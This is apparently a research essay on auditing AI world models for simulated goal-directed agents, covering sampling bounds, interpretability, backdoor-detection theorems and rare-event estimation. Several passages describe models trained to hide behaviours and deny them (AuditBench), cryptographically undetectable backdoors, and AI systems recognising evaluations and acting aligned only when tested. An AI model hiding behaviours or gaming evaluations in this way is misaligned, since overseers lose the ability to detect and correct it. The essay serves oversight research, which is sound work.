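MEG can give both false positives and false negatives when used as a test for detailed agents. The stored threshold always picks the better option here, so it scores 0.69 even though it is a coarse agent model. If the terms instead make both options worth exactly 10, every policy achieves the same utility, the most random one is a uniform guess, and MEG is 0. A world model could work through all of her reasons before finding the tie and still score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard use a similar case, in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

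MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not evidence that it is absent. The score also depends on which situations come up. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them into different situations, so a model that scores low on audit queries may score higher in use.

### A working definition

The best definition for an audit probably combines internal structure with the causal test. On this definition, a world model instantiates a detailed agent when its computation on a query holds separate values for what the agent believes and what the agent wants, uses both to compare at least two options, and would favour a different option if the consequences changed enough. The result need not reach the final answer, so the enlarged models that AutoToM runs and then discards, for example, should count.

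The definition also needs a minimum size. It currently covers a comparison of two options with three payoffs, which a useful predictor will probably make whenever somebody asks about an unusual deal. A simulation that small can hardly scheme, so a developer might count only agents that compare plans of at least five steps, or that bargain better than most people. This would bring the claim closer to the worry about simulated strategists, but someone would have to measure plan length or bargaining skill.

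### Tests that can only clear

Any definition will leave borderline cases, so it helps to have a test that errs in only one direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes such a test for whether a computation is a person. The moral concern is that an AI trying to predict people very accurately might build models of them that are themselves people, then delete millions of these models as it rejects hypotheses. The test would return 1 for every computation that is a person and either 0 or 1 for every computation that isn't, so 0 means "certainly not a person" and 1 means "don't know".

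An AI could use several of these tests together, because a 0 from any one of them is enough to rule out a person. This works only if no test ever returns 0 for a person. If ten tests each wrongly return 0 for one person in 1,000, together they could wrongly rule out up to one in 100.

A test could also be perfectly safe but useless. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Nonperson predicate* gives the example of a test that certifies only rocks as nonpersons. A useful test has to certify enough computations for a capable AI to run on. The entry also warns that optimizing for accurate models of humans may tend to expose loopholes in any test. In 2008 Yudkowsky had no nontrivial test.

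Detailed agents may be easier to rule out than people, because the definition doesn't mention consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also separates agency from consciousness. It adopts the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal. A computation can be an agent under that definition whether or not it has experiences.

Suppose the example predictor sends 9 million of its 10 million daily queries to a separate program that looks up a stored average and does nothing else. Anyone who has read that program can clear those queries. The remaining million get "don't know", and all 100 of the day's trigger queries must be among them. Trigger queries now make up 1 in 10,000 of the queries left to check, instead of 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 would miss every trigger query about 37% of the time, compared with 90% before.

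The causal test can't show that a query didn't trigger a simulation. If the answer stays the same when the payoffs change, the model may still have simulated the negotiator without using the result.

### Stored, producible and running

A model can "contain" a detailed agent in several senses. The agent is running if the model is instantiating it on the current query. It is producible if some permitted query would make the model instantiate it. It is stored if the weights already hold both the agent's particulars and a method for working through its choices. For example, a model trained on a head of state's speeches might store that person's aims and habits.

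A developer who means only that no detailed agent is running is making a very weak claim, because the model might be idle. The model can produce the negotiator without storing her, because the query supplies the details about her. A query might even supply an entire agent, including its method. The head of state, by contrast, could be stored but not producible if the product's software rejects every question about people.

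### Four forms of the claim

Let p(q) be the probability that the model instantiates a detailed agent on query q, given the randomness in how it generates its answer. A developer could then claim any of the following:

- The weights hold no method for instantiating a detailed agent on any input.
- For queries drawn from a distribution D, the average of p(q) is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.
- For every query q in a set X, p(q) = 0.
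- A training process produces a model that satisfies one of these claims with probability at least 1 − γ.

The safety bound that Bengio and colleagues derive for their predictor concerns the outcome of training, like the last of these.

The confidence level in the claim about D describes the audit procedure. If the true average were above ε, the audit would pass the model with probability at most δ. The probability that this particular model meets the limit also depends on how plausible the claim was before the audit, so it need not be 1 − δ. A model that meets the limit can still instantiate many agents. The example predictor satisfies the claim with ε = 1 in 10,000 and instantiates about 100 detailed agents a day.

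The claim about X implies the claim about any distribution on X, because an average of zeros is zero. Similarly, if p(q) is at most some small number η for every query, every average is at most η.

A distribution claim does not imply the same limit for every query, because it limits p(q) only if q is common. If q makes up a share D(q) of the traffic, p(q) can be at most ε/D(q). With ε = 1 in 10,000, a query that makes up 1% of the traffic can trigger a detailed agent at most 1% of the time. For a query that makes up one ten-millionth of the traffic, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If the limit ε held for every distribution on X, it would hold for every query in X, including the question about the negotiator, because for each query there is a distribution that consists entirely of that query.

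The claim about the weights implies the claim about X only if the surrounding software doesn't supply what the weights lack. For example, if a planning program gets probabilities from the predictor and uses them to compare the negotiator's options, the whole system instantiates a detailed agent, even if the weights alone could not.

The converse doesn't hold either. A company might offer the model through a form that accepts only a junction and an hour. No permitted query would make the model simulate the negotiator, although its weights could be used to simulate her choice. Once the company adds a free-text box, or someone copies the weights, the claim about X no longer covers how people use the model.

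A claim about training covers all the models that a process might produce, but the developer deploys only one. Suppose 99 in 100 training runs produce a model with no detailed agents. If the developer trains 20 models independently, the chance that at least one has detailed agents is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the developer then deploys the most accurate model, it could well be one with detailed agents, because they improve accuracy on some queries.

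### Random answers and long conversations

Many models choose each word at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same query can lead to different computations. This matters especially for a model like Qwen-AgentWorld, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, because one early word could determine whether the reasoning turns to the negotiator's motives. If p(q) = 0.01, an auditor who runs the query once has a 1% chance of triggering a detailed agent, but if 1,000 users send the query, at least one of them will almost certainly do so.

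Some software generates several answers and shows the user only the best. If each answer has a 1% chance of simulating an agent, the chance that at least one of ten does is almost 10%, and an agent counts even if the model simulated it only in a discarded answer. An auditor who turns off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable word, tests only one of the many paths the model could take in normal use.

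In a conversation, the context for each new turn includes the model's own earlier answers, so X has to include every context that a permitted conversation could build up. If p(q) is at most η for all of these contexts, a conversation of k turns instantiates a detailed agent with probability at most kη. With η = 1 in 100,000 and 50 turns, that is 1 in 2,000. If 1 in 100,000 is only the average rate per turn, and conversations average 50 turns, the same limit applies to the share of conversations affected. But the risk in a particular conversation could be much higher, and by the thirtieth turn about the negotiator the chance might be one in two.

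A detailed agent could also be spread over several calls to the model. For example, one call estimates what accepting is worth to the negotiator, another estimates what holding out is worth, and a third picks the larger number. No single call meets the working definition, but the three together do. A claim should therefore treat linked calls as a single computation.

### What to write down

A claim that somebody else can check needs at least seven fields. For the example predictor, a developer might fill them in like this:

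| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Instantiates a detailed agent, as in the working definition, that compares plans of at least five steps |
| Detector and its errors | A probe on the activations that misses 20% of instantiations and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 other queries |
| Permitted queries | Any English text of up to 10,000 words, including earlier turns |
| Distribution | Last month's queries, in proportion to how often users sent them; ε = 1 in 10,000, δ = 5% |
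| Sampling settings | Words drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities; one answer per query |
| Model version | The exact weights, with a digital fingerprint to identify them |
| Surrounding software | A named version of the input filter; no tools, and no memory between conversations |

If the developer retrains the model or connects it to a planning program, the old claim doesn't automatically cover the new system.

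The probe's errors can affect an audit's result as much as the model's behaviour does. Suppose all 100 of the example predictor's daily trigger queries produce agents of the size in the table. The probe would catch about 80 of them and also give about 1,000 false alarms. An auditor who counted every alarm as a real agent would estimate a rate of 1.08 in 10,000 and fail the model, although the true rate is a tenth of the limit.

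## Inspecting the weights: what it can and cannot show

The probe in the example claim has to run again on each query. An auditor might hope instead to settle the claim for every possible query by reading the weights once. That is a reasonable goal for a very small or narrow model. Current methods fall well short of it for a large general model, and even a complete reading would probably show that the model can simulate the negotiator.

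### Two kinds of looking inside

"Looking inside a model" can mean analysing its weights without running it, or running it on chosen queries and recording the activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares analysing the weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, needs activations or other internal states from a running model.

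Recording activations can improve the detector, but it doesn't expand the set of queries tested. The random audit of 10,000 queries would have a 90% chance of missing every trigger query even if it checked each query perfectly, so full access to the activations wouldn't reduce that chance.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on models whose hidden behaviours they knew. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The document method was inspired by a 2025 auditing exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The team then trained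 all 56 models not to admit their hidden behaviours.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. It did this 16 times per model with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

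Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Three of these tools read activations on just 50 generic prompts, so they may detect little of a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. Part of the problem was also that the investigator often made poor use of the evidence it had.

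Another tool ran the models through 106 ready-made scenarios, and its usefulness clearly depended on the choice of queries. With its transcripts, the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 using chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the scenarios mostly offered chances for high-stakes sabotage and weren't designed to cover every kind of behaviour.

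These success rates limit what a clean audit can show. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 58% of hidden behaviours and never gives a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.42/1.42, or about 30%. A method that missed one in 20 would lower it to about 5%. The true rate of false alarms is unknown, because every model in the exercise was hiding something and the investigator always made ten guesses.

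A stronger investigator would probably do better today. It is unclear whether detailed agents would be easier to find than these planted behaviours. Nobody trains a world model to deny that it simulates people, which should make an auditor's job easier. However, some planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies, while a simulation of the negotiator might affect only one number on one rare query.

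### Planning machinery without a plan

Research on puzzle-solving networks shows how a model can store a method for planning without storing any plan. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator to plan with. Its activations form a grid that matches the board. A linear probe applied to the activations at each square could predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network changed them when they turned out to be blocked.

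To check that the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with both a short and a long solution. They made 25 for each of two types of intervention, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 for each type. Changing the activations in the network's last layer to favour the long route made the player walk that route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

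*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) identifies the weights that build such routes in a network of the same type. Some activations mean, in effect, that a box on a given square will move right. The network applies the same small block of weights at every square to pass that activation to the next square on the right. Other blocks make the route turn. When a route runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase it, which lets another route replace it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

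The weights therefore hold one general method for extending a route. The route through a particular level exists only in the activations, after the model has received that level, so even someone who read the weights perfectly would not find it there.

A world model could likewise store a single method for weighing a person's options and apply it to the negotiator, a general or a bidder, with the query supplying the details. This is only an analogy, because the Sokoban network plans its own moves and doesn't simulate anyone else's. But if a world model does work this way, an auditor who searches the weights for particular agents may be searching for the wrong thing.

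### How researchers chose the test positions

An earlier study of chess shows how much a finding about planning can depend on the queries. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's separate search program. Of 900,000 puzzles, the study kept only the 22,500 (one in 40) that Leela solved and a weaker network could not.

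On these puzzles, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The researchers also overwrote the activations on the square where that move would land, which lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. They expected two other squares to matter: the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered to create the replacement activations. Among the remaining 61 squares, even the one with the largest effect would have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

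Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard puzzles, because people also judge many positions without calculating ahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. This is a sound way to show that look-ahead exists, but an auditor who wants to show that something is absent could miss it by testing inputs that don't trigger it. If the researchers had tested only puzzles that the weaker network could solve, they might have seen much less look-ahead, or none, in the same weights.

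The Sokoban study was less selective. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, all played on levels from a standard unfiltered collection. They used handmade levels only for the interventions. But Sokoban requires planning far more often than the situations a world model would ordinarily simulate, such as traffic at junctions or rainfall.

The chess study also doesn't show a detailed agent under the working definition, because it follows one line of play and doesn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer sequences and alternative moves.

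### The best case for reading weights

The Sokoban results also support the best argument for weight inspection. When a model works through the negotiator's choice, some of its weights have to carry out each step. If an auditor could show, by explanation or formal proof, that no combination of the weights carries out these steps, the result would cover every query. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly note that their account of the weights applies to all inputs, whereas an explanation traced on one prompt is valid only for that prompt.

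The argument works best for narrow models. If a small network forecasts rainfall from pressure and humidity readings and has no mechanism for comparing options, no input will make it simulate an agent such as a negotiator.

Finding no weights that specialise in planning is weaker evidence against planning in a general language model, because a query can supply the method as well as the details. A user could write out a negotiator's payoffs, then tell the model to multiply each one by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the larger total. A model that follows written instructions could do this without specialised weights. To rule this out, the auditor would have to show that the model can't follow such instructions, but almost any useful language model can.

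Finding planning machinery in the weights would suggest that the model can produce a detailed agent on some query, but it wouldn't show how often users send such queries or how capable the agent would be. Weight inspection is therefore most informative when it finds no such machinery, provided the auditor can trust that the inspection didn't miss any.

### How much of a network researchers can explain

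That trust requires an account of the whole network, and *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how hard one is to produce, even for tiny networks. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for fully understanding neural networks.

One of them has 10 weights and picks out the smaller of two numbers. The researchers used the signs and sizes of the weights to divide all possible inputs into six regions, each with a simple formula for the output. They showed that the network is right everywhere except in a sliver containing about one input in 13,000. They calculated this figure without running the network on any examples, and it closely matches the error rate they measured.

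This method doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to analyze this way. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but they couldn't show that the trained network works the same way.

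By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let one estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as running random examples would with the same amount of computation. ARC also hopes to use such estimates for very rare outputs. An auditor looking for detailed agents would only need to know that the 11 unexplained neurons don't compare anyone's options. One can rule out such comparisons on other grounds in a network this small, since it only ever receives ten numbers, but the unexplained part of a large language model could contain almost anything.

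The Sokoban network, which is among the best understood of its size, is also partly unexplained. It has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the channels largely by looking at their activations, and couldn't label 21. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that carry planned routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those in the other 37, which include the 21 unlabeled channels, still cut it by 10.5%.

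### Splitting the weights into parts

Newer research tries to split a network's weights into parts that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical.

One of their test networks takes five numbers, most of which are usually zero, compresses them into two, and uses those two to estimate the original five. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns, b is an adjustment, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In a simple example, the five columns of W are arrows of length 1.2, evenly spaced around a circle, and each entry of b is −0.45.

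If the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, the two numbers in the middle are the first arrow. The first output is 1.2² − 0.45 = 0.99, nearly right. For the two neighbouring arrows, 1.2² × cos 72° − 0.45 is just below zero, and the two arrows on the far side give larger negative numbers, so all four of those outputs are 0. Only the first column matters on this input, because shrinking or deleting any of the other four arrows doesn't change the answer, while deleting the first makes it wrong.

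The method has to discover this without knowing that the columns are the natural parts. It works as follows:

1. Write W as the sum of many simple grids of weights, here 20, which start out with no particular meaning.
2. Train small helper networks to predict, for each input, how much each part matters, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, run the network, and penalise any change in the output.
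4. Penalise high importance, so that each input relies on as few parts as possible.
5. Penalise any difference between W and the sum of the parts.

Training on all of these penalties at once left five parts that matched the five columns. The other 15 shrank almost to nothing.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a stronger version to a small language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). This version shrinks parts at random and also searches for the combination of changes that does the most damage. They split 24 grids of weights into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, only 205 of these mattered at any one position in a text. Many had recognisable functions, and editing a single part changed how the model predicts emoticons. They were the first to take apart the weights of a whole language model in this way.

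For an auditor, the method's main weakness is that, although it divides up the weights, it still has to run the network on examples to find which parts matter. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) compares three such methods, all of which use examples to determine which parts belong together. If none of the examples triggers a computation, these methods are unlikely to separate it from the rest.

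Even if the examples include some trigger queries, the method could miss the parts that respond to them. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as in use only if its average importance across the data is above one in a million. Suppose one text in 100,000 is a trigger query, as for the example predictor, and a part is fully important at one word in 20 of such a text and nowhere else. If all the texts are equally long, the part's average importance is one in two million, so they would not count it.

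The reconstruction's average loss wouldn't reveal the omission. The original model has an average loss of 2.71 per word, and the parts together have a loss of 2.72 without the small remainder that the method sets aside. Suppose trigger queries depended on that remainder, and removing it added 10 to the loss on every word of those queries and nothing elsewhere. If those queries made up one word in 100,000, the average would rise by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the gap between the two losses.

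The labels are also approximate. When the researchers kept only the parts the method judged important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. They also searched for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant parts. A short search found a way that changed the output moderately, and a search 16 times as long found one that changed it beyond recognition.

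Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be too rare to matter for most purposes, and that demanding complete robustness could exclude good explanations. That is reasonable for understanding what a model usually does, but the claim "this model contains no detailed agents" is about what it does in rare cases. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

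### What theorems about backdoors add

These obstacles might only reflect the present state of research. Some mathematical results also address what someone with the full weights can detect, but they concern backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it respond differently to a secret trigger.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and picks an ordinary function f from a known class F of functions that answer yes or no to each input. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. After seeing the trigger, the attacker picks a second function f* from F, which must disagree with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

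The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which pair it received. It sees the function's complete description, which for a network means all its weights, and can also request random examples of the function's outputs.

The defender gets an input because some hidden input behaviours leave no usable trace in the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this result to a large class of deep networks. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could make the ordinary and altered functions perfectly symmetrical, and the defender could then only guess.

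If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best winning probability that any strategy can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number d is the VC dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is. The winning strategy uses random examples to predict what the answer to the given input should be, repeats this several times, takes a majority vote and compares the result with the actual answer.

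This works well only if dε is small. If answers are altered on one input in 100,000, the rate of trigger queries in the example predictor, d has to be well below 100,000. A neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

Defenders with realistic computing power face a further limit. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For example, defending a decision tree of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all circuits of moderate size, which includes almost any practical computation. The attacker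 can scramble the circuit so that even a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger can't tell that anything is wrong.

This last result relies on deliberate scrambling, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. It therefore doesn't show that a detailed agent would be undetectable if it arose through training rather than being planted. However, the experience with AlgZoo suggests that networks can be very hard to read even without scrambling.

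The positive results don't transfer easily to world models either. The winning strategy is to look for an answer that differs from what the ordinary function would have given. When a world model simulates the negotiator, there is no ordinary version to compare it with, and the simulation may produce the same answer as a coarse model, or a more accurate one. An auditor who looked for wrong answers could therefore miss the simulation.

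The trigger queries should share the cues that training ties to detailed simulation, so an auditor who finds one can look for similar queries. This would be harder if the triggers were random, because they might have nothing in common.

The value of having the query is the part of the theorems that carries over best. In them, a defender who sees the weights and the input together can sometimes detect what nobody could detect from the weights alone. A static auditor, who has only the weights, will never see the buyer's question about the negotiator, but a check that runs during use can have both the weights and the question.

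## Testing on sampled queries and estimating rare ones

An auditor who can't settle the claim by reading the weights can run the model on a sample of queries and count how often it instantiates a detailed agent. A count of zero still gives an upper limit on the rate, but that limit is loose unless the sample is very large, and it applies only to queries from the same source as the sample. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting, but so far mostly for simpler events, such as a language model producing a particular word.

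### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws n queries independently from the model's traffic, and a detector that never misses finds no detailed agent on any of them. If the true rate of instantiation is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The chance drops to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one detection more than 95% of the time, and the auditor can report with 95% confidence that

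p ≤ 3/n

A detector that catches only a fraction s of instantiations makes a clean result more likely, so the limit rises to 3/(ns). For the example predictor, with its 10 million queries a day, the two formulas give:

| Clean queries | Upper limit on the rate | Instantiations still possible | If the detector misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 a day | 3,750 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 a day | About 38 a day |
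| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 80 days |

The true figure is about 100 a day, and a clean audit of 10,000 queries gives an upper limit about 30 times that. To get a limit of one in a billion, an auditor has to run as many queries as the predictor answers in 300 days.

Real detectors also give false alarms. The example claim sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and relies on a probe that misses 20% of instantiations, so supporting it takes 3/(0.8 × 0.0001) = 37,500 clean queries. But the probe also has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which means about four false alarms over that many queries. Even a model with no detailed agents would produce a clean run only about 2% of the time. Someone therefore has to check each alarm with a slower, more reliable method. If one turns out to be real, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The auditor can't discard that sample and start again,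 because drawing new samples until one is clean would eventually pass almost any model.

The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. If 10,000 queries come from 200 conversations of 50 turns each, and results tend to be similar within a conversation, the sample may provide little more information than 200 independent queries. The limit would then be closer to 3 in 200.

### When use differs from testing

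A limit for the tested queries can carry over to different traffic if the difference is not too large. Let T(q) be the probability of query q in testing and U(q) its probability in use, with p(q), as before, the probability that it triggers a detailed agent. If no query is more than r times likelier in use than in testing, then

rate in use = Σ U(q) p(q) = Σ T(q) × [U(q)/T(q)] × p(q) ≤ r × (rate in testing)

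Suppose questions about unusual offers make up 1 in 1,000 test queries, but then a company with bargaining software signs up and they become 1 in 50 real queries. The ratio r is 20. A clean audit of 10,000 queries is now consistent with up to 60 instantiations per 10,000 queries, or 60,000 a day. The rate would get that high only if nearly all instantiations happened on the queries that became more common, which is plausible for unusual offers.

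In practice, r is hard to know because most free-text queries occur only once, so an auditor can't compare their frequencies individually. Comparing the frequencies of categories is easier, but it assumes that the mix of queries within each category stays the same. If a category was missing from the tests, r has no limit. It also has no limit when a user chooses the queries, since they can send only the question that triggers a detailed agent. Protecting against such a user requires a claim about every query, which testers usually probe by adversarial search.

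Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test conditions than on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they put no upper limit on emissions in ordinary driving, because the tests never reproduced the conditions in which the software cut back the controls.

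Language models can also respond to signs of a test. Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems are already "fully aware that they are being evaluated". He argues that an AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. The post doesn't measure how often current systems recognise a test, or how often they change their behaviour when they do, so its claim about them is an expert's judgement.

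A predictor can fail in the same way without being deceptive, because test queries may need less detail than real ones. An auditor might invent a seller in two sentences and ask whether she will accept, whereas a real buyer might paste in two years of the negotiator's emails. In the earlier example, a detailed model of the negotiator reduced the expected loss by about 0.29, for a penalty of 0.20. With so little information about the invented seller, a detailed model might only move the forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability. That would reduce the expected loss by about 0.02, which is less than the penalty. A well-trained predictor would therefore pass the test by giving the coarse answer, and then simulate the real negotiator in detail.

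Using logged queries from real users would fix this problem for past traffic. For future traffic, Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, suggests testing on a deliberately broad distribution. The paper's example is a model that infers the current year from each input and behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough to trigger the change, because other details won't fit. A tester could also randomise the president's name and other details that aren't yet known, so that at least a few of the articles look right. An auditor of a world model could similarly randomise the negotiator's terms, history and emails. But trigger queries might be extremely rare in such a distribution, so the auditor would need a way to estimate their probability without sampling one.

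### Sampling the likely triggers more often

If an event has a probability far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no case of it. The sample then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change by multiplying each case by U(q)/T(q), the ratio of its original probability to its new one.

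Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the example predictor's queries is an unusual offer, 1 in 100 unusual offers is a trigger query, and no other queries are triggers. An auditor who runs 10,000 unusual offers will find about 100 triggers. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a case, because unusual offers are 1,000 times as common in the audit as in use. The estimated share of triggers among all queries in use is 100 × (1/1,000)/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

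However, if the predictor also simulates generals in detail, an auditor will never find this from the sample, and the estimate will be too low. Adding some ordinary queries makes the estimate right on average, but in a single audit, probably none of those queries would make the predictor simulate a general.

Wu and Hilton tested this approach on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of words or characters drawn independently of one another, and the rare event was that a chosen token (roughly, a word) became the model's top prediction. For each of eight kinds of input, they used 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs.

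Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the network's gradients used to identify which inputs made the target word more likely. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split each sample's activations just before the output into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent. The importance sampling methods gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, and all three beat ordinary sampling.

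This early work covered random inputs but turned off the randomness in the model's output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the query and estimated how often a model's random answers would be harmful. It used five models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights and 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable word, but when it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

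To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by pushing its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is less informative for lower probabilities, because even an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs only about once in the 10,000 reference answers.

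Their most worrying result for an auditor is that rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ways, without trying to get round any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19. If detailed simulation is as sensitive to wording, an auditor who finds that p(q) is tiny for "Will she sign?" learns little about p(q) for "Is she likely to accept these terms?"

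An auditor could use importance sampling to estimate how often a model instantiates a detailed agent, but would need a detector that reads activations, whereas the judge Angell and colleagues used reads only the answer. The detector would have to read the original model's activations, because pushing a model's activations might itself create or destroy a detailed agent. The auditor already has to run each sampled answer through the original model to calculate its weight, and can apply the detector then. Finding the direction to push in is harder. Angell and colleagues found theirs by comparing activations on safe and unsafe examples, so an auditor would first need some confirmed examples of detailed agents.

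### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. One in a billion, for example, is nine successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with perhaps 1,000 random inputs and scores each by how close it comes to producing the event. It keeps the top 100, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and changes the copies slightly at random without letting any fall below the lowest score among those 100. Then it repeats the process. If the event appears after nine rounds, the estimate is about 0.1⁹.

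In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this to the models and target words that Wu and Hilton had used. It is hard to make small changes to text, so they changed the activations near the end of the network instead. The score was the gap between the model's support for the target word and for the strongest rival.

They also found a problem in the earlier comparison. Importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest words because it never finds an input that produces them. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor wouldn't know those probabilities and could easily mistake an unadjusted zero for a clean result.

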